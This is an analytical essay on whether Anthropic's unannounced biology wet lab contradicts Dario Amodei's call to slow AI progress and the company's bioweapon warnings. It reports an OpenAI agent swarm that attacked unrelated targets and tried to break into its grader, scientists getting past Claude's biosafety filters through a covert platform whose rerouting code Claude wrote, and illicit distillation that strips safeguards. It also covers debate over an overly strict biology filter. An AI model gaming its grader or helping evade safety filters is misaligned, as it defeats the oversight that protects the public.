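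The earliest known public mention of that lab came from the SynBioBeta conference, held in San Jose on 4–7 May. The organisers' report of Kauderer-Abrams's conversation there says that Anthropic "has opened wet labs to run its own basic research".

On 30 June Anthropic held an event in San Francisco called The Briefing. According to Anthropic's *The Briefing*, the company livestreamed it, and the speakers included the chief executives of Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb and the head of research at Genentech. The main product launch, according to R&D World, was Claude Science, a workbench that connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. Kauderer-Abrams also announced Anthropic's preclinical work at the event. Such work normally includes tests on cells and animals, so an attentive viewer could have inferred that Anthropic would need a laboratory somewhere, but not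 that it already had one.

Two announcements in August, however, could easily have led readers to conclude that Anthropic had no lab. The first was about protein designs that outside firms had tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that the "wet-lab checks were not done in-house", which was true of that project. The second was about the Model Hardware Standard, which lets Claude operate lab machines. Deutscher noted that Anthropic developed it with HHMI and that several outside organisations were testing it.

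Anthropic also advertised for laboratory staff. The Reuters story, as carried by Geo News, cites a LinkedIn post seeking someone to expand procurement and other operations, and a listing on the jobs site Jobera for an expert in "protein and nucleic acid characterization", work that would usually require a lab. Companies that want to hide a lab do not usually recruit for it publicly. But Reuters called the LinkedIn post "recent" and gave no date for the Jobera listing, so neither shows what the public could have known in the spring.

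### How good is the SynBioBeta evidence?

Much of the argument that the lab was not secret depends on one sentence about wet labs in the SynBioBeta report, which Kauderer-Abrams may never have said. The report quotes him several times, on training Claude and on safeguards, but this sentence is not in quotation marks. It appears in the writer's summary of Anthropic's plans, which begins "The short version". The writer may have heard about the labs on stage, in conversation or from someone else.

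The details suggest a well-informed source. Anthropic's public statements about biology had mostly concerned tools for scientists and, after the April purchase, drugs, so a writer guessing at the lab's purpose would probably have guessed drug discovery. SynBioBeta instead wrote "basic research", which matches Anthropic's description in September of the lab's focus as "fundamental biology research".

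SynBioBeta's report has no publication date, but its wording fits the week of the conference. It places the conversation "on Tuesday", which was 5 May, and the Coefficient Bio purchase "last month".

A later article offers some support for that timing. *Anthropic is rewriting the rules of drug discovery with Claude Science* (2026), which the Cypriot telecoms company Primetel posted on its website on 7 July, says Kauderer-Abrams had revealed that Anthropic was recruiting biologists, "constructing physical wet labs" and developing its own treatments. The article cites no sources, and its list closely follows SynBioBeta's headline, which describes Anthropic as "Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big on Drug Discovery". If Primetel's writer took the list from there, the article doesn't independently confirm that the labs existed, but it would show that the SynBioBeta report was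 online by early July and had readers outside biology. Either way, by July a web search for Anthropic's wet labs could have turned up a mention of them.

### When the lab opened

Anthropic says it formed the research group in spring 2026 but hasn't given a more exact date, and the group could have existed for a while before it had a working lab. *The Scientist*, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, reported more directly that, according to the company, Anthropic "had been quietly operating the lab since the spring of this year".

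If SynBioBeta's phrase "has opened" was accurate, the first lab space opened between late March and the first week of May. The word "Building" in the headline suggests that part of the lab was still unfinished. The lab would have been running for between four and a half and six months when Reuters published its story on 18 September.

Anthropic's refusal to tell TechCrunch how many months the lab had been open is therefore hard to understand. TechCrunch reported the refusal on 23 September, the same day Anthropic disclosed in its own post the season in which the group was formed. The refusal concealed very little and made the company look evasive.

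### What Anthropic kept quiet

The critics are right that Anthropic did not tell the general public about the lab. It did not announce it in the spring or summer, although it announced the February partnerships and livestreamed the June event. It confirmed the lab's existence only when reporters asked, and it declined to describe the work, though SynBioBeta had published the lab's purpose in May.

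Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for its silence. It may not have wanted to worry the drug makers that buy Claude, and scientists often keep work to themselves until they are ready to publish, as Mestre's team in Copenhagen did. These are guesses, because nobody at Anthropic has publicly explained why it said nothing about the lab.

A stronger charge of secrecy would need evidence that Anthropic misled people, and none of the coverage reports that it denied having the lab. When Reuters asked, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed the lab on the record. The two sources asked for anonymity, which suggests Anthropic had not authorised them to talk, but most companies forbid staff to discuss internal projects with reporters.

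The technical report on the enzyme system is also evidence against concealment. Anthropic could hardly have published its own scientists' experiments without revealing that it had a lab, so it was probably going to disclose the lab that autumn anyway. It has since publicised the lab by announcing a second finding from what it calls its "biology research lab". The finding is the first 3D structure of a vault, a kind of large hollow particle, from a prokaryotic cell, such as a bacterium.

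The evidence therefore fits an unannounced lab that specialists could have heard about from May. "Quietly" is a fair description, but "secret" is fair only if it means that most people did not know about the lab.

### Did Anthropic have to tell anyone?

A company can still be at fault for staying quiet if it had a duty to speak. In the United States, the best-known rules on genetic engineering in laboratories are the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. They bind only institutions that receive NIH support for this type of research. Those institutions must have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments and includes at least two members from outside the institution. Since June 2025 they have also had to post the minutes of the committee's meetings online. A company that pays for its own work can choose whether to follow the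 guidelines.

Anyone who possesses a "select agent", one of a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must register with the federal government, even if their work is privately funded. Anthropic says that its lab works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2 and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. If that is accurate, the lab would have no select agents of human disease to register. Registration would not have informed the public anyway, because the government does not publish a list of registered laboratories.

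California's rules mostly concern workers, waste and chemicals. Employers whose staff handle germs that spread through the air need a written biosafety plan. Businesses that store more than set amounts of hazardous chemicals or compressed gas must file an inventory with a local agency, and larger producers of medical waste must register. So local officials may have known about Anthropic's lab for months. None of these rules requires a company to announce a lab or describe its research to the public.

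Cities can go further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, applies the NIH guidelines to private companies and requires a permit for work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Reuters and TechCrunch gave the location of Anthropic's lab only as the San Francisco Bay Area, which contains about a hundred cities, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a local rule applies. Bot Mutiny found no reporting that the lab had broken any rule. Anthropic may have a biosafety committee that it has not mentioned, whereas a university lab with NIH money would have had to make clear whether it had one.

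The charge of hypocrisy depends more on what Anthropic has asked of others than on the law. The company has campaigned for openness about AI models. It endorsed a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their frontier models and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require developers to disclose a laboratory.

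Amodei signed an open letter urging Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen each order for dangerous sequences and keep a record of it. NSCEB (2026), a newsletter from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, reports that he was one of 69 signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. Such a law would also cover orders from Anthropic's own lab. Amodei would be a hypocrite if his lab avoided sellers that screen, but no one has alleged that. The critics also don't cite any occasion on which Anthropic called for other companies to make their laboratories public.

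A critic could still say that Anthropic failed to live up to the spirit of its campaign. Anthropic wants outsiders to see how AI developers handle dangerous capabilities, so it could have volunteered that it was opening a biology lab to work with its own models. This is a reasonable complaint about candour, but Anthropic has not demanded such disclosure from anyone else.

### "Then quietly builds"

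The lab existed at least four months before the warnings of September 2026, so the word "then" in Smith's headline, which places the lab after the warnings, is wrong for those warnings.

Anthropic's warnings began before September. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, prompted by the model's improving test results. In January 2026, a few months before the lab opened, Amodei published an essay on the risks of powerful AI in which biological weapons were among his gravest concerns.

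Smith's "then" is correct, since the lab opened after those warnings, but Anthropic's move into biology was not sudden. Between the Senate testimony and the lab's opening, the company published Amodei's hopes for AI in biology, sold Claude to biologists, announced two research partnerships and bought a biotech startup. The lab extended work that Anthropic had pursued openly while it issued the warnings.

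## Does running the lab contradict the call for a slowdown?

Whether the lab contradicts Amodei's call for a slowdown depends on what he wanted to slow. He published the call on his website, and *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) covered it the same day.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He expects progress "will still seem fast", and says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

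Two developments had changed Amodei's mind over the preceding months. The first, he writes, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. He says this process, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

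Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies and called on governments to require it of them.

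The second step, which Anthropic can't take alone, is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that those governments comply.

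The only new obligation Anthropic accepted unconditionally on 12 September was to let evaluators in. The limits on speed belong to the second step and depend on other companies. A critic can still point out that the central sentence uses "we", which must include Anthropic, and that a company can slow down without a treaty.

### Disease in the essay

Amodei begins the essay with medicine. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November, he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), recalling that he started out as a biologist looking for treatments and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the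 most effective way to speed that work up.

Readers of the September essay therefore met the case for AI in biology before the case for slowing down, but that order doesn't make the two compatible. If AI will cure most diseases within a decade, holding back more capable models for a year or two could delay some cures, and people will die in the meantime. Amodei accepts a trade-off of this kind when he writes that failing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless. A defender of the lab could go further and say that lab work makes sense during a slowdown because it gets more medical benefit out of existing models.

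### What counts as hypocrisy

Philosophers who write about hypocrisy have mostly studied people who blame others. R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), asks what is wrong with a hypocrite's criticism when it may be true. He argues that anyone who blames another person takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites instead protect themselves from disapproval that they readily direct at others, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's.

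Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) gives a tighter definition, on which someone is hypocritical about a rule if they are disposed to blame others, but not themselves, for breaking it and have no good reason for the difference. Fritz and Miller argue that such a person loses the standing to blame others over that rule, because the right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons, which the hypocrite's double standard denies. The rule itself may still be a good one, so AI development could badly need slowing even if Amodei had no standing to blame others for failing to slow it.

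These definitions exclude several things that people often call hypocrisy. One is mere inconsistency, a mismatch between two statements or between a statement and an act, which can come from carelessness. Another is weakness of will. A doctor who smokes while telling patients to quit is weak-willed if she thinks she should quit too, since she acts against her own judgement and would admit it. She becomes a hypocrite if she scolds her patients and excuses herself. The definitions also exclude people who change their minds, because their old conduct followed their old view.

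Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter calling on developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. He writes that such ideas "made little sense back then", since researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he says, the models are capable enough that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His earlier opposition to a pause is therefore no evidence of hypocrisy. Neither is the decision to open the lab, which Anthropic made in the spring, before the events that he says convinced him. He announced his standard on 12 September, so only Anthropic's conduct after that date can break it.

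The essay is fairly even-handed about blame. Amodei warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, says that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to them. This matches the self-examination Wallace asks for, at least in words.

The public may be using a looser idea of hypocrisy than the philosophers do. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reported that people dislike hypocrites largely because condemning a behaviour falsely implies that the speaker avoids it. Participants were much more forgiving of someone who condemned a behaviour but admitted to it. This may be why critics found the word "quietly" useful. Anthropic was well known for building frontier models, but few people knew that it had a lab, so readers could feel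 that the company had misled them.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out in full, the critics' argument has to run roughly like this:

1. Amodei says that AI companies should slow the improvement of AI models' capabilities.
2. Anthropic's lab is part of that improvement, or speeds it up.
3. Anthropic excuses itself from a standard to which it holds other companies, and has no good reason to do so.
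4. Anthropic is therefore a hypocrite.

The first premise is true, though Amodei wants a slower pace and has ruled out a halt. This makes the second premise harder to establish than it looks, because a company that favours a slower pace can still make some progress without breaking its word. The critic needs to show that the lab helps Anthropic improve its models faster than a company serious about safeguards would.

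### Is laboratory biology AI development?

The second premise is false if "frontier development" means only training new models and finding better ways to train them. Scientists who grow bacteria and measure RNA are doing neither. The enzyme project used a model that Anthropic had already trained, and learning what the enzymes do won't make Claude a better programmer.

The project also does not bear on either of the developments that alarmed Amodei. An AI system speeds up recursive self-improvement by writing training code or planning experiments on other AI systems, and knowledge of phage genetics does not help with either. A swarm of agents becomes more dangerous as it gets better at hacking and worse at obeying. Biology has its own dangers, but they come from what people could do with a pathogen, not from how fast AI improves.

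One of Amodei's harshest reviewers proposed something close to what the lab does. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argues that much of AI's unrealised value lies in technology that companies built in the last two years and customers have barely learned to use. She suggests that Anthropic could stay extremely valuable by helping people apply its existing models instead of racing to superintelligence. She had business software in mind, and Anthropic used one of its most powerful models for the enzyme search. But using a finished model on a scientific problem is still application, which nobody in this debate has asked companies to slow.

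### Could the lab make Claude more capable?

The wider reading of the second premise is more plausible, because the team that runs the lab puts most of its effort into training Claude. According to SynBioBeta, Kauderer-Abrams said that Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model trained extensively in biology, and that each release since has had more of this training.

Laboratory results could improve a model fairly directly. Researchers could ask Claude to predict how an experiment will turn out, then run the experiment and check the prediction. Claude can't have memorised the answer because nobody has published it. If the researchers reward correct predictions during training and repeat this many times, the model should get better at predicting biology.

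The drug developer Xaira Therapeutics already does something similar. Its head, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, said onstage with Kauderer-Abrams in May that Xaira switches off single genes in cells, or treats the cells with chemicals and growth factors, and measures what changes. It then trains models on the results. He said these models can begin to predict what happens when scientists alter two or three genes together, or work with a type of cell that wasn't in the training data.

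Whether Anthropic trains Claude on its lab results is unknown, and none of the company's reported statements address it. SynBioBeta's writer mentions "wet-lab feedback loops" as part of the company's bet, and wonders whether models can get beyond human knowledge "by closing the loop with experimental results". The article attributes neither phrase to Kauderer-Abrams. Anthropic has one team for both the training and the experiments, which would make such a loop easy to set up. But the results it has published, such as the detection of a set of short RNAs, look like ordinary molecular biology rather than the mass production of training data.

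If lab results do help to train Claude, that would literally count as improving "the capabilities of AI models", since Amodei's sentence makes no exception for useful capabilities. But it would matter much less given the reasons he gives. He is worried about AI that builds better AI and about swarms that ignore their instructions, and a model could become an excellent biologist without becoming better at building AI or more likely to act as part of such a swarm.

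A critic could reply that much of AI research, like biology, lacks clear right answers to train against, because researchers must choose promising experiments and make sense of messy results. If Anthropic learned to train models well on uncertain questions in biology, it could probably reuse some of the method elsewhere. The lab would then contribute indirectly to general progress in AI. This is speculation, and no published evidence shows that such a transfer has happened.

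Automating the lab raises a slightly different issue. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that automated lab work could bring "meaningful acceleration in so many different processes", and said the goal of the in-house work was "to operate at the largest possible scale", as Geo News reported. Neither phrase sounds like a plan to slow down. Connecting Claude to a pipetting robot changes what the model can do in the world without changing the model itself. Amodei treats this as important, since one of his reasons for dismissing a pause in 2023 was that models could not yet act as agents "in any coherent way". The issue is mostly one for the future, because human scientists currently carry out all of the lab's experiments.

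The lab also probably has little effect on the pace of AI compared with the things Amodei named. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If so, that speedup is much better evidence than the lab for a critic who wants to show that Anthropic is moving too fast.

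### The charge that needs no lab

That evidence supports a stronger accusation that doesn't involve the lab. Amodei warns about increasingly capable models, and his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. He also writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen at Anthropic. The second premise of this accusation is plainly true, and the argument depends on whether Anthropic has a good reason to continue building them.

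The day after the essay appeared, Amodei said in television interviews that he agreed with Coxon, the researcher who had resigned over the danger. Olson replies that if he truly agreed, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially anything that helps AI agents create their own successors. She finds the essay vague and says its most concrete proposal, the embedded evaluators, "simply kicks the can down the road". She concludes that Amodei "still wants it both ways", because he believes Anthropic can safely build and control systems while conceding that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside them.

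Anthropic's standard answer to the demand that it stop alone is that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (as quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In his November essay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

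The answer about front-runners is partly convincing. People often support a rule for everyone that they would not follow alone. Someone can campaign for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money, and a fishing crew can ask for quotas while it still fishes at the old rate. The rule would burden them as much as anyone else, and acting alone would achieve little. Neither is a hypocrite under Fritz and Miller's definition, as long as they don't blame others for doing the same.

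The defence has limits. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar one in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), about wealthy people who favour an equal society but keep their money. They can say that one person's gift would hardly reduce inequality, but it would still help those who received it. Similarly, a pause by Anthropic wouldn't stop the race, but it would take one of the leading companies out of it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so Anthropic can't claim that its own pace makes no difference.

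*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) starts from that concession. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and succeeds commercially, leading competitors to copy it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and that its rivals copy this too. He considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for encouraging rivals to race. He also notes that, as Amodei admits, a company can influence others from second place.

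There is some evidence for the race to the top. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on the day of the September essay. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same". A promise from a competitor within hours is roughly what Amodei's theory predicts, though it was an easy promise for Altman to make.

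How much the evaluators can achieve is also disputed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fraction of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. If he is right, the one step Anthropic took on its own won't restrain it much.

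Yet Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, and argues that his concern takes second place to commercial ambition. This is a serious criticism, but it describes weak resolve or badly ordered priorities more than pretense. Olson's complaint fits the word "hypocrisy" even less well. She objects that Amodei asks for too little, which makes it easier for Anthropic to comply. Evidence that his standard is too low doesn't prove that Anthropic fails to meet it.

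Olson does offer an example of people who went further. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, called for a voluntary moratorium on specific types of gene-splicing experiments that they thought might be hazardous. They said they would put off such work themselves and asked scientists elsewhere to join them. Most of the research resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Their approach worked, though they had less to lose than Anthropic does, since no rival laboratory stood to gain a large commercial or military advantage by ignoring them. Still, their example shows that a group can stop one dangerous line of work without abandoning its field, which is a smaller demand than the general pause that Amodei rejects.

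### What Anthropic slowed down later

The slowdown essay was six days old when Reuters published its story about the lab, so nobody could yet tell whether Anthropic would keep to it. More evidence came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

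The Straits Times adds that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training and that he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. These measures delayed the work he had said should slow down, and no law or agreement required them. They are evidence against the view that the September essay was empty talk, although outsiders can't know when the training would otherwise have begun.

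Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. But Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times points out.

Of everything Anthropic has done since September, this comes closest to breaking a standard its chief executive set. Amodei calls the 14-day period experimental and says the company may lengthen it. If the longer wait is meant for a law that binds every developer, the shorter one is a first step by a company that would fall behind if it alone waited longer, and the reasoning about shared rules applies again. That excuse will get weaker if the period is still 14 days after several more models.

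The waiting period also shows most clearly where the lab stands, because it separates research that improves AI from all other uses of AI. Anthropic could use a new Claude model to study phage enzymes during the model's first two weeks without breaking the rule. If the life sciences team instead used the model in that period to plan experiments whose results would train the next Claude, Anthropic would break the rule, and the lab would be part of what Amodei wants to slow. The embedded evaluators are supposed to examine how Anthropic trains its models, so they should be able to tell whether this happens.

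## Does the lab contradict Anthropic's warnings about biology?

Anthropic warns that a capable AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Slower development would only postpone that problem. Anthropic's lab could add to the danger by handling something harmful, or by teaching Claude things that a weapon-maker could use. Even a critic who accepts that the lab is harmless could object that Anthropic allows itself biology that it denies to others.

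### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic has never argued against using AI in biology. In September 2025 it called AI "fundamentally a dual-use technology" and, in the same text, praised customers for using Claude to speed up biological research and automate experiment design. It wanted to keep malicious people from misusing the abilities that make AI promising for scientists. Running a biology lab is consistent with this view, provided the lab doesn't make misuse easier.

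The warnings have become more serious as Claude has improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report of 10 September, explains that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, tested well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The filters on those models mostly served to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

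Many security specialists share the concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most that AI would enable less skilled people and states to develop one.

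### Five cases of worrying research

All five cases in Anthropic's threat report involve working scientists who got around the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries.

One case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models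 instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's better models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter didn't block it because the applicants proposed to weaken a virus.

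The remaining cases concerned toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a program to optimise them, and the stated goals included new painkillers. Another redesigned toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filters hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe.

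Anthropic does not claim that it caught anyone making a weapon or that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked whether the company had caught a bioweapons programme, and Anthropic says it cannot tell. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* gives this uncertainty as one reason Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries.

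Outsiders therefore cannot check Anthropic's judgement, and the report itself contains reasons for caution. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so they are not direct evidence of how much those models would help a weapon-maker.

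Gounder, a physician, credited Anthropic in her subheading with having "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". That is more than Anthropic claimed, since three of the five projects largely got past its filters before it banned the accounts. Her stronger point is that Anthropic acted voluntarily, and she saw no legal guardrails that would have stopped the research if it hadn't.

Anthropic's suspicions rested on some combination of a dangerous subject, a disguised user and links to a state or its military. Work in biology was not enough by itself to raise them. A critic who wants to use the threat report against the lab would have to find something comparable in the lab's own work.

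### What the lab handles

Bot Mutiny quotes three safety conditions from Anthropic's post of 23 September: biosafety levels 1 and 2 only, no pathogens that can infect humans, and human scientists at the bench. A lab that keeps no pathogens can still need level 2 precautions, for example because it grows human cells, which might carry an undetected virus.

The one project that Anthropic has described in detail fits these conditions. Phages cannot infect people. Some species of *Staphylococcus* cause disease, but Yoon and colleagues took their infection data for that bacterium from published work. If the conditions are accurate, there is little reason to fear an escaped germ, as Smith's headline could suggest. An accident in such a lab might conceivably make a worker ill, but it would be very unlikely to start an epidemic.

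The conditions are less reassuring about the lab's future work. Anthropic's list describes what the lab does now, but labs often change projects, and Anthropic can change the rules because it sets them itself. As Bot Mutiny noted, Anthropic mentions no biosafety committee or other outside oversight.

Human involvement is the condition most likely to change. Anthropic says it wants a new way of doing biology in which AI agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", and Amodei has said that Claude may one day run the equipment itself. Having people do the work today while hoping to automate it later is not a contradiction. But the people are also a safeguard, because a scientist mixing the reagents may notice an odd or dangerous instruction and refuse to follow it, whereas a robot will carry it out.

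Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts want to avoid that problem altogether by favouring AI systems built for particular research tasks, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, over agents that plan and act on their own. Either approach poses little risk in a lab that handles only harmless microbes. But Anthropic's protocol for laboratory machines could let customers connect Claude to robots in labs with more dangerous material, where the risk would be greater. Anthropic told Reuters that human oversight is essential, but did not say in that remark how much oversight it would require.

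### What Claude learns

Biosafety levels describe precautions against the material in a room and don't measure the danger of information. The researcher who redesigned toxins with Claude did that work on a computer. A more serious version of the charge is therefore about Claude's training, because the team that runs the lab also teaches Claude biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic trained the model, so it is warning about a danger it helped create. The lab probably contributed little to this model, which came out in June, at most a few months after the lab opened. The lab could contribute more to later models if Anthropic uses its results to train them.

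Anthropic relies on its safeguards to provide the benefits of such a model without the danger, but its threat report describes a way around them. In "illicit distillation", other developers secretly collect huge numbers of Claude's answers and train their own models to imitate them. Anthropic says it has disrupted such attacks by seven Chinese labs since February. According to its research, the copying can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology even if the collected answers contain little biology, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

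So whatever Anthropic teaches Claude about biology has some chance of reaching people it cannot screen. The company had seen no such attacks on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, but the models it sells widely are exposed. This is a good argument for caution about making Claude better at biology, but a much weaker one against having a lab, since Anthropic could train Claude on biology papers and databases without one.

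### Restrictions on other biologists

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all questions about biology. A classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers, redirected these questions to a less capable model. Anthropic admitted at the time that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting.

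Anthropic later said that refining the filter before release would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A broad block let people in other fields use Fable 5 immediately but hindered biologists. The company also argued that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a toxic part of snake venom.

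*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist that month, questioned whether the danger justified the restrictions. The biologist argued that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants special limits on one kind must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. Anthropic had published scores from its biological risk tests, but outsiders could not see the questions, the model's answers or how the company graded them.

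To judge Anthropic's standards, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test that outsiders can inspect, and reported finding several mistakes within an hour. One question was which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes belonged to a mouse. Another was which sample contained a contaminating bacterium, but the DNA in the sample given as the answer matched a fungus.

These mistakes are embarrassing, but they are weak evidence about the secret tests, which the biologist conceded "could be perfectly fine". Anthropic also has a sensible reason to keep the tests secret, because a detailed test of weapon-making skills could help someone learn them. Anthropic could still let independent specialists inspect the tests in private, and the biologist acknowledged that some people may already have seen them.

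Another of the essay's criticisms supports having a lab. The biologist accused Amodei of assuming that more intelligence would greatly speed up medicine, when the real constraint is how slowly data can be collected from living things. A company that accepted this criticism might well build a wet lab to collect that data.

Later events left Anthropic open to the accusation that it was doing biology it denied to others. On 7 August Anthropic loosened the filter that sent biology requests to a weaker model. In the company's own testing, this cut the number of rerouted requests by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help with far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology.

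The phrase "relaxed its own bioweapon safeguards" in Gagadget's English web address probably refers to this change. It is misleading because Anthropic relaxed the filter mainly by letting through harmless questions that it had caught as a precaution. This leaves less room for error, but Anthropic kept its block on research it considers dual-use.

After August, the people the filter still hindered most were professional biologists, the people most like Anthropic's own team. On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that those in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models for now. Four weeks later it announced an enzyme search for which its own scientists had used Mythos 5, a model available only to a small group of vetted partners. An outsider who tried the same search on Fable 5 might have run into the filter, since virology was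 on the list and phages are viruses.

Protein design offers a similar contrast. The day before the Reuters story, Anthropic published *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), which describes how an internal research model made more than 30 biology programs about four times faster on average. At the time, Fable 5 was still sending outsiders' questions about molecular design to a weaker model.

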